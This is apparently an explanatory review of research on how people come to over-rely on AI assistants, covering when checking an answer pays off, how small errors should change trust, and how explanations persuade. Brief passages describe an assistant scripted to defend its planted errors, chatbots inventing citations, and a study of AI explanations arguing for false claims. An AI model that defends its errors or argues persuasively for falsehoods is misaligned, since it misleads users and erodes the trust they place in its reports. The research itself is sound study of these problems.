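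In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The figures were 44% and 3% in a repeat, and 35% and 1% when the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically. In the conditions without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI attempted more questions and got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

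Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they answered "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, people without AI answered "I don't know" 41% of the time, compared with 8% for people with AI. Based on the average results, people without AI lost about half a cent per question, and people with AI lost about 6 cents.

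Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could know when making it. When rewards and penalties are equal, people can expect to gain by answering if their chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that is read as a probability, they could expect to gain almost 5 cents per question by answering. Their decision to answer was consistent with their beliefs, but those beliefs were badly wrong, since they answered correctly 17% of the time.

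Those beliefs also had some basis. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to such models had reason to expect a correct answer. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, the change would mostly be an improvement.

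### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Both studies infer people's thinking largely from their final answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also used a browser extension to log people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses as they worked. They asked 77 people from two universities to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. An assistant based on GPT-4 helped the participants, and the researchers had planted errors in its replies, including 11 in its summary and 20 in its travel advice. For those two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a person's finished work.

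In the trip-planning task, heavy overreliers copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Light overreliers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to start by reading the task. In the ranking task, light overreliers read the assistant's reply and then ranked the items on their own, while heavy overreliers went back to the reply for each item. When summarizing, light overreliers made small corrections in particular places, while heavy overreliers scrolled through the page and pasted long passages at the end. In a fifth pattern, based on only nine participants, people paused for a long time before asking the assistant and then accepted its answer. They seem to have had doubts but did not manage to check the answer successfully.

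Liu and colleagues argue that the usual measures, which score results, cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They turned to behaviour logs, which only partly solve this problem because a person with good reason to trust an assistant may also paste whole paragraphs. The patterns in the logs are also only correlations. The researchers' software found 154 clusters of similar behaviour, and they based their interpretation mainly on 18 that were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

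### When checking is worth the effort

Most checks of a fairly accurate AI find nothing wrong. If 3% of its answers contain an error, a user who checks 100 of them will find about 97 correct, and may reasonably decide that the time is better spent on other things. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that programmers who only skim an agent's changes to software are weighing effort against benefit, and that shallow review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the harm from a missed fault feels remote. The book also describes an experiment in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

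The argument can be written as a rule. A user should check when

(chance of error) × (loss from the error) × (chance that the check finds it) > (cost of checking).

Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when the average loss the check prevents is greater than the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 3% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and checking takes a dollar's worth of time. If an error would cost $10, the check prevents an average loss of 0.03 × $10 × 0.8 = $0.24, which is less than the dollar it costs. If an error would cost $5,000, the check prevents an average loss of $120. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $42. A misspelled name on a dinner invitation is well below that for most people, while cancelling a subscription that holds the only copies of a family's photographs is probably well above it.

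A user who follows this rule for a hundred $10 tasks will check none of them and accept every error, so their overreliance rate will be 100% and they will lose about $30. Checking every task would have cost $100 and saved $24. This user has overrelied if the word means accepting wrong output, but not if it means relying on the AI more than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. A high overreliance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people are behaving unreasonably.

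Finding an error is also only useful if someone can correct it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In their model, the net benefit of checking is

The expected net benefit of checking an AI answer is (chance of AI error) × (chance of finding it) × (stakes × worker's own chance of success − cost of redoing the task) − (cost of checking). Reliance becomes overreliance when this value is positive and the worker accepts the answer without checking it.

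The stakes are the benefit of success plus the loss from failure. Under the simpler rule, a $1 check is worthwhile when $50 is at stake, because it would prevent an average loss of $1.20. But if the worker would get the task right only 75% of the time and redoing it costs $10, the benefit of the check falls to 0.03 × 0.8 × ($37.50 − $10) = $0.66, which is less than the check costs.

Huang and colleagues prove that very small differences in workers' ability to find errors can produce abrupt differences in their behavior. The simpler rule helps explain why. With $50 at stake, a worker who finds 80% of errors should check, but one who finds 60% should not, because the check would prevent only $0.90 in losses, less than it costs. The less skilled worker therefore skips the check and lets every error through, rather than just slightly more errors than the other worker.

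The model also separates the worker's interests from the employer's. Suppose an error costs a company $5,000 but costs the employee who missed it only $20 in embarrassment. A check is worth $120 to the company but $0.48 to the employee, who will rationally skip it. Teaching the employee about AI errors would not change this kind of overreliance, because it doesn't come from bias or a mistaken belief about the AI. However, these results describe idealized workers who know all the relevant quantities, and real users often don't.

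### Whether users know the error rate

People generally know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people, chosen to match the US population, in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, 18% thought it rarely did, and 2% never.

But applying the rule requires an error rate, and "sometimes" could mean 1% or 30%. If a check again costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, it is worthwhile for losses above $125 at a 1% error rate and above about $4 at a 30% error rate. Some respondents said they would like to know how often AI is wrong and on which topics.

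The chance of error varies from question to question, so one average error rate would not be enough either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models wrongly answered 39% of the clear questions they attempted and 52% of those that left out necessary information. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge to warn the reader.

Learning an AI's error rate from experience is slow. If an AI is wrong 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that 20 thorough checks in a row will find no errors. Even after 20 checks that find no errors, a user can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%. A user who follows the rule and never checks low-stakes answers gets little evidence about how often the AI is wrong. A check can be worth more than the loss it prevents because it also improves later decisions, which the simple rule doesn't account for. It can therefore make sense to check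 unimportant answers occasionally.

People may also misjudge how much effort checking takes. In three studies with 2,691 participants, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks, and that their time estimates were further off after they used AI. The studies did not cover checking, but they give reason to doubt that users accurately judge the time and effort it takes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research finding that people rely on AI more when checking takes more effort, as the rule predicts for a rational user. The research also finds that people overestimate what language models know, which would lead even a rational user to check too little.

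### Whether scrutiny rises with the stakes

Many people describe their checking in a way that fits the rule. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they did so at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always did. Some checked work that would go to a client, and others didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, and Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when an error is hard to spot. These answers are self-reported, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful.

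People rely on AI less and answer more accurately when researchers put money at stake. In the film experiment with reminders before every question, people asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake, down from 5.3 without it, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Shaw and Nave saw a larger change, but they combined money with feedback. Apart from the lottery, both studies put only a few cents at stake per question, so their results can't show how carefully the same people would check an answer that could cost them $5,000.

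In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly observed whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions along with the chatbot's answers, half of which were correct. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others accepted the chatbot's answers by default. Their existing trust in chatbots influenced whether they checked more than the properties of the answer did. Some of those who always checked assumed, wrongly, that the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

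The experiment did not test whether people check more when the stakes are higher, because every question carried the same small reward. But under the rule, people should also check more when an error is more likely, and someone who treats every answer alike does not. The experiment also raises doubts about how well checks work. People who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but people who consulted ordinary web pages did not. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so the result may understate the value of web searches in general. Still, a user who assumes that a quick search will find 80% of errors may be too optimistic.

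### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

The payments in these experiments gave participants little reason to check. Yazan and colleagues paid about £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence for each correct answer. Suppose a chatbot is wrong half the time, and a participant who would otherwise accept its answer can find the right one with a one-minute check. The check earns an average of 5 pence but takes about 21 pence worth of time. By the cost-of-checking rule, a participant who cared only about money should have accepted the answers and finished early. Some people checked anyway, out of curiosity or conscientiousness, but those who didn't may well behave differently when a mistake would have consequences for them.

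The AI systems in these experiments were also wrong far more often than people would tolerate in everyday use. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they will accept 40 errors in every 100 answers from an AI that is wrong half the time, but only two or three from an AI that is wrong 3% of the time. The laboratory results therefore exaggerate how many errors people accept in everyday use. They don't necessarily exaggerate the overreliance rate, because someone who meets one error in 33 answers has less reason to watch for errors and may miss a larger share of them. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

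Another criticism is that researchers choose errors that are unusually easy to believe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Participants got 67% of questions right when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong. They were also slightly more confident when it was wrong, and spent less time on those questions (63 seconds versus 71). This is probably because the AI's errors matched their own wrong first guesses, which random errors would do less often. Liu and colleagues went further and told their assistant to defend its errors in the article summary when people questioned it. Participants therefore could not find an error by asking the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim, which many users would consider a check.

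But errors that are easy to believe may make up a larger share of AI errors as models improve. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that two models had both answered badly in a public comparison. Current models could answer most of them, so the researchers kept one and wrote five new ones, looking for topics where sources conflict or are only partly correct. If the remaining errors are mostly of this kind, they will be rarer than the errors in these experiments but about as hard to notice.

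Reports from outside the laboratory confirm that people accept AI errors when the stakes are high. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, using three language models to identify cases where people had relied on an AI without adequate checks. The number of such cases grew as AI spread between 2015 and 2025. In one well-known incident, lawyers submitted a brief that cited six court cases an AI had invented. However, the database can't show how often overreliance happens, because people rarely report an unchecked answer that turned out to be right.

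## What small errors do to trust

Small errors often give users evidence about an AI's reliability without their having to check anything. The user with the dinner invitation saw the assistant misspell a guest's name and miscount a list, and later that evening approved a cancellation because the description sounded right. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how much a misspelling and a miscount reveal about how the assistant handles subscriptions.

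### Discounting an error

Users discount an error when they notice it but don't treat it as evidence of how the AI will do on other tasks. For example, a user who thinks there is a 3% chance that the assistant will botch a cancellation might see it write "Katherine" for "Catherine" and still think the chance is 3%, perhaps calling the misspelling a quirk.

Forgiving an error is different from discounting it. A user can feel no annoyance at the misspelling and keep using the assistant, yet read its next message more carefully. A user who never counted the guests hasn't discounted the miscount either, because they never had the evidence. A user who finds "Katherine" in their own address book can rightly judge the misspelling irrelevant, because the assistant copied the name faithfully. Their estimate also stays at 3%, but they can give a reason that someone else could check.

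Any of these users might press "Approve", so researchers who record only what people press can't tell who has discounted an error. To find out, they need to ask people for their estimates before and after they see the error. The best-known experiments mostly measured what people did next, and their results conflict.

### Abandoning an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in a statistical model more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used data such as test scores and interview quality to predict the percentile rank of real past students among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some people saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some made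 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

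The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and in a second task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

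These participants gave the model's errors a lot of weight instead of discounting them, but their situation differed from that of the user with the dinner invitation. The model's admissions forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average, which is a large error, and people were betting on the same task they had just seen it get wrong. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the effect disappears as the AI's error in the feedback gets smaller. It was also reasonable for people to lower their estimate of the model after seeing it miss, but they were wrong to prefer a forecaster who missed by more.

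### Following a faulty robot

A year later, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in a study of people guided by a robot during a staged fire. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study, describes how a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led a total of 42 volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards a back exit instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

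Every volunteer followed the robot, however badly it had guided them before. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers had expected the earlier failures to put people off. Two of them had previously found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task (Robinette and Wagner, 2015, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency also did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that, under time pressure, the robot became an "authority figure". The volunteers can't have had a good reason to think its earlier failures irrelevant, because it had failed at the same task, guiding people through the same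 building.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues measured attitude and behaviour separately. Forty people each visited a house for lunch with a "friend" who had not yet arrived, and found the friend's robot there. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for others it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. It then asked all of them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice onto a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it supplied.

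People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as people did with the working one. Compliance depended more on the request, including whether people could undo its effects. With only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

The participants with the faulty robot took its errors at least partly into account, since their ratings fell. Their explanations suggest other reasons for complying. In a later paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the researchers sorted both groups' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 people (65%) described something like being on autopilot, such as finding a request odd but following it anyway. Eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they would not normally have done it, and six (15%) expressed regret. Some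 participants saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have trusted the university rather than the robot.

Even so, researchers often use compliance to measure trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. People asked an open question, as in the robot house, may give a different reason.

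In the forecasting studies, behaviour changed more than attitude. People who had seen the model's errors were, on average, about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, but most bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. The robot's visitors, by contrast, thought less of the robot but still did what it asked.

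The different choices people faced help reconcile the two sets of results. The forecasters had two options side by side, plenty of time and a record of scored results, and they could reject the model without effort. The robot proposed a single course of action in the middle of an unfamiliar situation, where refusing meant working out what to do instead. Someone who has lost some trust in an assistant will act on that loss more readily in the first situation than in the second. An approval request from an AI agent is more like the second, since it arrives in the middle of a job and offers one proposal to accept or reject.

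In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust*, people lost more trust in a household robot when its errors were bigger. They went through an interactive storyboard in which the robot did ten tasks correctly or with small or big errors, and then an emergency occurred. But Salem and colleagues cite an argument from research on computer interfaces that accumulated small errors may damage trust more, and for longer, than a single large one.

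### Errors by generative AI

Language models can fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, yet succeed at tasks people find hard. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

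Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The researchers drew a price at random, and a participant who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid about a cent less than people who had seen it fail on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). In a questionnaire, however, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than errors on complex ones did, so here too attitudes changed without a clear change in behaviour.

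Bids fell by 6 cents, which looks small compared with the fall in the tool's success rate. If the tool failed on new diagrams as often as in the demonstration, using it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. People may have partly discounted the errors, or ten examples may have only partly shifted their existing beliefs about AI. Someone who gave their past experience as much weight as about 23 such examples would lower their bid by about 6 cents. Bids also depended on whether people thought they could describe a diagram well enough for the tool to draw it.

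Most people start with high expectations of AI. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people sets of 12 trivia questions and asked them to guess their own score and another person's or an AI's. Without feedback, people expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic. People who saw the real scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than people who had done equally well.

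Feedback on trivia taught these participants about trivia. Users who see a misspelling and then face a cancellation have to generalize from one task to another, which is what Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and then asked again. They define the change in belief as

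Δ = (belief after seeing the other answer) − (belief before).

When the other answer is wrong and a person discounts the error, Δ is zero. The researchers collected almost 19,000 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, beliefs did not change.

Many of those zeros are probably sensible. A wrong answer about Japanese literature may reveal little about a model's arithmetic, and people seem to consider how closely tasks are related. In *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a pilot study with only nine participants, people tended to trust a robot more after it had failed at an unrelated task than after it had failed at a related one. But people can also generalize badly from a few answers. Vafa and colleagues found that short interactions left people overconfident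 about the largest models, and that where mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model could therefore do worse on the questions people chose to give it.

Two imaginary models show how a better model can make more mistakes in use. The first can only do arithmetic, and its user learns to give it nothing else. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all three. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but it gets the single-variable calculus wrong, which the first is never asked to do.

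Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, which they call human projection. People who assume this see failure on an easy task as a sign of very low ability and success on a hard one as a sign of very high ability. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that OpenAI has since replaced. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people. When they saw it fail, they lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy for people.

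Dreyfuss and Raux then tested errors outside mathematics, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were odder than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. After the odder mistakes, 39% of people chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a similar finding that people distrust object-detection software and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that look easy.

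People in these studies took odd mistakes and mistakes on easy tasks very seriously, which seems to conflict with the diagram experiment. One difference is that participants in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts and then a summary with the percentage of errors. They therefore had less need to infer anything from the kind of error, whereas everyday users don't get such a summary.

Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned the result each time. The AI solved 66% of easy and hard problems alike, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of people ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers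 presented it as a black box. Many people apparently inferred from its success on hard problems that it must also be better at easy ones, despite the failures they had seen. Similarly, a user impressed by an assistant's legal summary might excuse its spelling mistakes.

### How much a slip should count

A simple calculation shows how far one slip should move an estimate. Suppose there are two kinds of assistant. A reliable one botches 1% of serious actions, such as cancelling the wrong subscription, and an unreliable one botches 10%. The user can't tell which kind they have, but thinks the odds are 80 to 20 that it is reliable. The expected risk for the next serious action is

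0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Now suppose that small slips, such as misspelled names, appear in 20% of sessions with a reliable assistant and 40% of sessions with an unreliable one. The user sees a slip. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 80 × 0.2 to 20 × 0.4, which is 16 to 8, or two to one. The expected risk becomes

(2/3) × 1% + (1/3) × 10% = 4.0%.

The table shows how the risk changes with other experiences, if each session is independent of the others.

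| What the user has seen | Chance that the assistant is unreliable | Expected risk per serious action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 2.8% |
| One session without a slip | 16% | 2.4% |
| One session with a slip | 33% | 4.0% |
| One session with a slip, then one without | 27% | 3.5% |
| Three sessions, each with a slip | 67% | 7.0% |

This user should therefore worry a little after one slip and a lot after several in a row. Good sessions should restore trust more slowly than a slip reduces it, and it takes three good sessions to bring the risk back below 2.8%. People may regain trust faster than that, since in one experiment, vigilance after a visible failure faded after a single correct task.

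The rise from 2.8% to 4.0% changes few decisions. If a check costs one dollar and finds 80% of errors, the cost-of-checking rule makes checking worthwhile for losses above about $31, down from about $45. A user who could lose $5,000 should have checked even before seeing a slip, so if they approve the action unchecked, discounting the misspelling is only a small part of their mistake. A 4.0% risk also doesn't mean the user should give up the assistant, since they might get 5% of such actions wrong themselves.

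The result depends on the ratio between the two slip rates. If slips appear in 20% of sessions with reliable and unreliable assistants alike, the odds remain 80 to 20, the risk stays at 2.8%, and a user who ignores the slip is right to do so. If they appear in 5% of sessions with a reliable assistant and 50% with an unreliable one, a single slip raises the risk to 7.4%. A slip could even be reassuring if the assistants that handle serious actions best also made the most spelling mistakes. Calling an error a quirk therefore assumes that an assistant that slips often is no more likely than any other to fail at something important.

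Real users don't reason with exact figures like these, and they may not follow Bayes' rule even roughly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge whether faces in photographs belonged to someone over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. A standard Bayesian model predicts that people who are nearly certain will change their judgments relatively little when the AI disagrees, but they changed them more than people who were unsure. Although the experiment concerned single recommendations rather than an AI's errors, it is a reason to treat the calculation as a standard for judging people's reactions, not a description of them.

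### Apologies and corrections

Assistants often apologize for small errors or correct them, which can change how users interpret the errors. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the myth. All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 on average when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

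Some participants seemed to discount the error. One wrote, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew," and added that the correction had reinforced their trust in its accuracy. Another thought Drew had believed the statement and been willing to check it. However, Drew made an error in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether self-correction restored trust to what it would have been without an error.

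Users can reasonably keep trusting an assistant that corrects itself, if reliable assistants correct themselves more often than unreliable ones. In the example with two kinds of assistant, suppose that the reliable one corrects half of its slips unprompted and the unreliable one corrects a quarter. After a corrected slip, the odds that the assistant is reliable are 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 to 20 × 0.4 × 0.25, or four to one. These are the same odds as before the slip, so the risk is again 2.8%. After a slip that the user had to find, the risk is 4.9%. Drew's corrections were not evidence of reliability, because the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction.

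An apology after the user complains is weaker evidence of reliability. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, observe that chatbots, unlike people, have no difficulty saying sorry. If reliable and unreliable assistants both apologize whenever a user objects, the apology should not change how reliable the user thinks the assistant is after the error.

In one experiment, 162 people chose between apologies for three chatbot errors. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving and teamwork, cited an article that did not exist, and gave the wrong time for a reservation. People generally preferred apologies that explained the cause of the error, but for the biased career advice they favoured ones that acknowledged its emotional impact. They considered the invented article a serious error but had no clear preference about how the chatbot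 should apologize for it. The experiment did not measure whether people relied on the chatbot afterwards.

People usually call an error minor when it did little harm. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018), for example, classes a household robot's errors by whether participants thought the consequences "big" or "small". But how much harm an error does is separate from how much it reveals about the system's reliability. An invented article does almost no harm to a reader who looks it up and finds nothing, yet it is a strong reason to look up the other sources in the same answer. A wrong reservation time could ruin an evening but reveal only that the chatbot had confused two time zones.

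### Whether small and serious failures go together

ChatGPT 3.5's failures in mathematics had nothing to do with how hard the problems were for people. These results support treating an easy failure as no worse a sign than a hard one, but they don't support dismissing it as a quirk. Suppose a user doesn't know whether their model solves 82% of problems or 60%, and that difficulty makes no difference to either rate. The weaker model fails 40% of the time and the stronger one 18%, so any failure, on an easy problem or a hard one, is about 2.2 times as likely to come from the weaker model. The user should therefore count a failed sum that a child could do the same as any other failure.

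Dewey is a better example for people who excuse odd mistakes. Parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful even though some of its errors were ones no human would make, so a system can make strange errors and still perform well overall. But the calculation depends on whether systems that make more of these errors also fail more often when it matters, and none of these experiments compared systems in that way. Dreyfuss and Raux note that it is still largely unknown whether AI systems rank the same across tasks, so that the one that is better at spelling is also better at everything else.

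A person who makes small errors may still avoid serious ones, because people take more care when more is at stake. A careless speller, for example, may check three times before transferring money. Users may expect the same of an assistant. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience and generosity. The predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's, and people with more experience of AI predicted no better. The study didn't cover care or mistakes, but someone who expects an assistant to share their preferences may also expect it to share their sense of which actions need double-checking.

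Without measurements, a user can still consider what might have caused the slip. If the assistant wrote "Katherine" because that spelling is more common in the text it learned from, it produced a plausible name instead of copying the one it was given. The same fault could put the wrong identifier into a cancellation request, especially if two subscriptions have similar names. The miscounted guest list is less relevant to the cancellation if the assistant only has to pick one item from a short list, and more relevant if it had to count the subscriptions to conclude that one was a duplicate.

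## How detail and explanation make a claim convincing

The household assistant could write only "You are paying twice for the same film service," or it could add that both charges are on the March bank statement and that nobody has used the second account since January. Most people would find the longer message easier to believe. The added details justify more trust only if the assistant is less likely to produce them when its claim is false.

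### Convincing and informative descriptions

A description is convincing if people accept a claim more often with it than without it. It is informative if it raises acceptance more for true claims than for false ones. The table gives an invented example of a description that is convincing but not informative.

| | Claim alone | Claim with description |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60% | 75% |
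| False claims accepted | 40% | 55% |

Acceptance rises by 15 percentage points in both rows, so readers believe more claims but are no better at telling true ones from false ones. If readers had still accepted only 40% of the false claims, the description would have been informative too.

A description like the one in the table can still improve decisions when the AI is usually right. If 90 of 100 claims are true, the description leads people to accept 13.5 more true claims and 1.5 more false ones on average. That is a gain unless accepting a false claim does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a true one does good. If only 50 are true, people accept 7.5 more of each on average, and the description does net harm whenever accepting a false claim does more harm than accepting a true one does good.

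### Explanations

An explanation might persuade readers because they follow its reasons and find them good, or because they take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI knows the subject. Readers might also respond to length alone, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Some of Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

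| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7. They were likely to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% of those that came with an explanation.

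People usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

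### Explanations without content

If people are persuaded partly by the mere fact that a reason is given, then an empty reason should persuade them too. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information, as in "You are paying twice because there are two payments."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Poyiadzi et al., 2025) reviews the few studies that have tested AI with placebic explanations, which give no real information, and the results are mixed. In one study, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI's classifications compared with no explanation. In another, they changed trustworthiness ratings as much as real explanations did. But a third found that they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. Content did matter when people had to learn something. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people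 solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

### Explanations for false claims

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that argued for falsehoods. In the study, 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise it. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written to support it.

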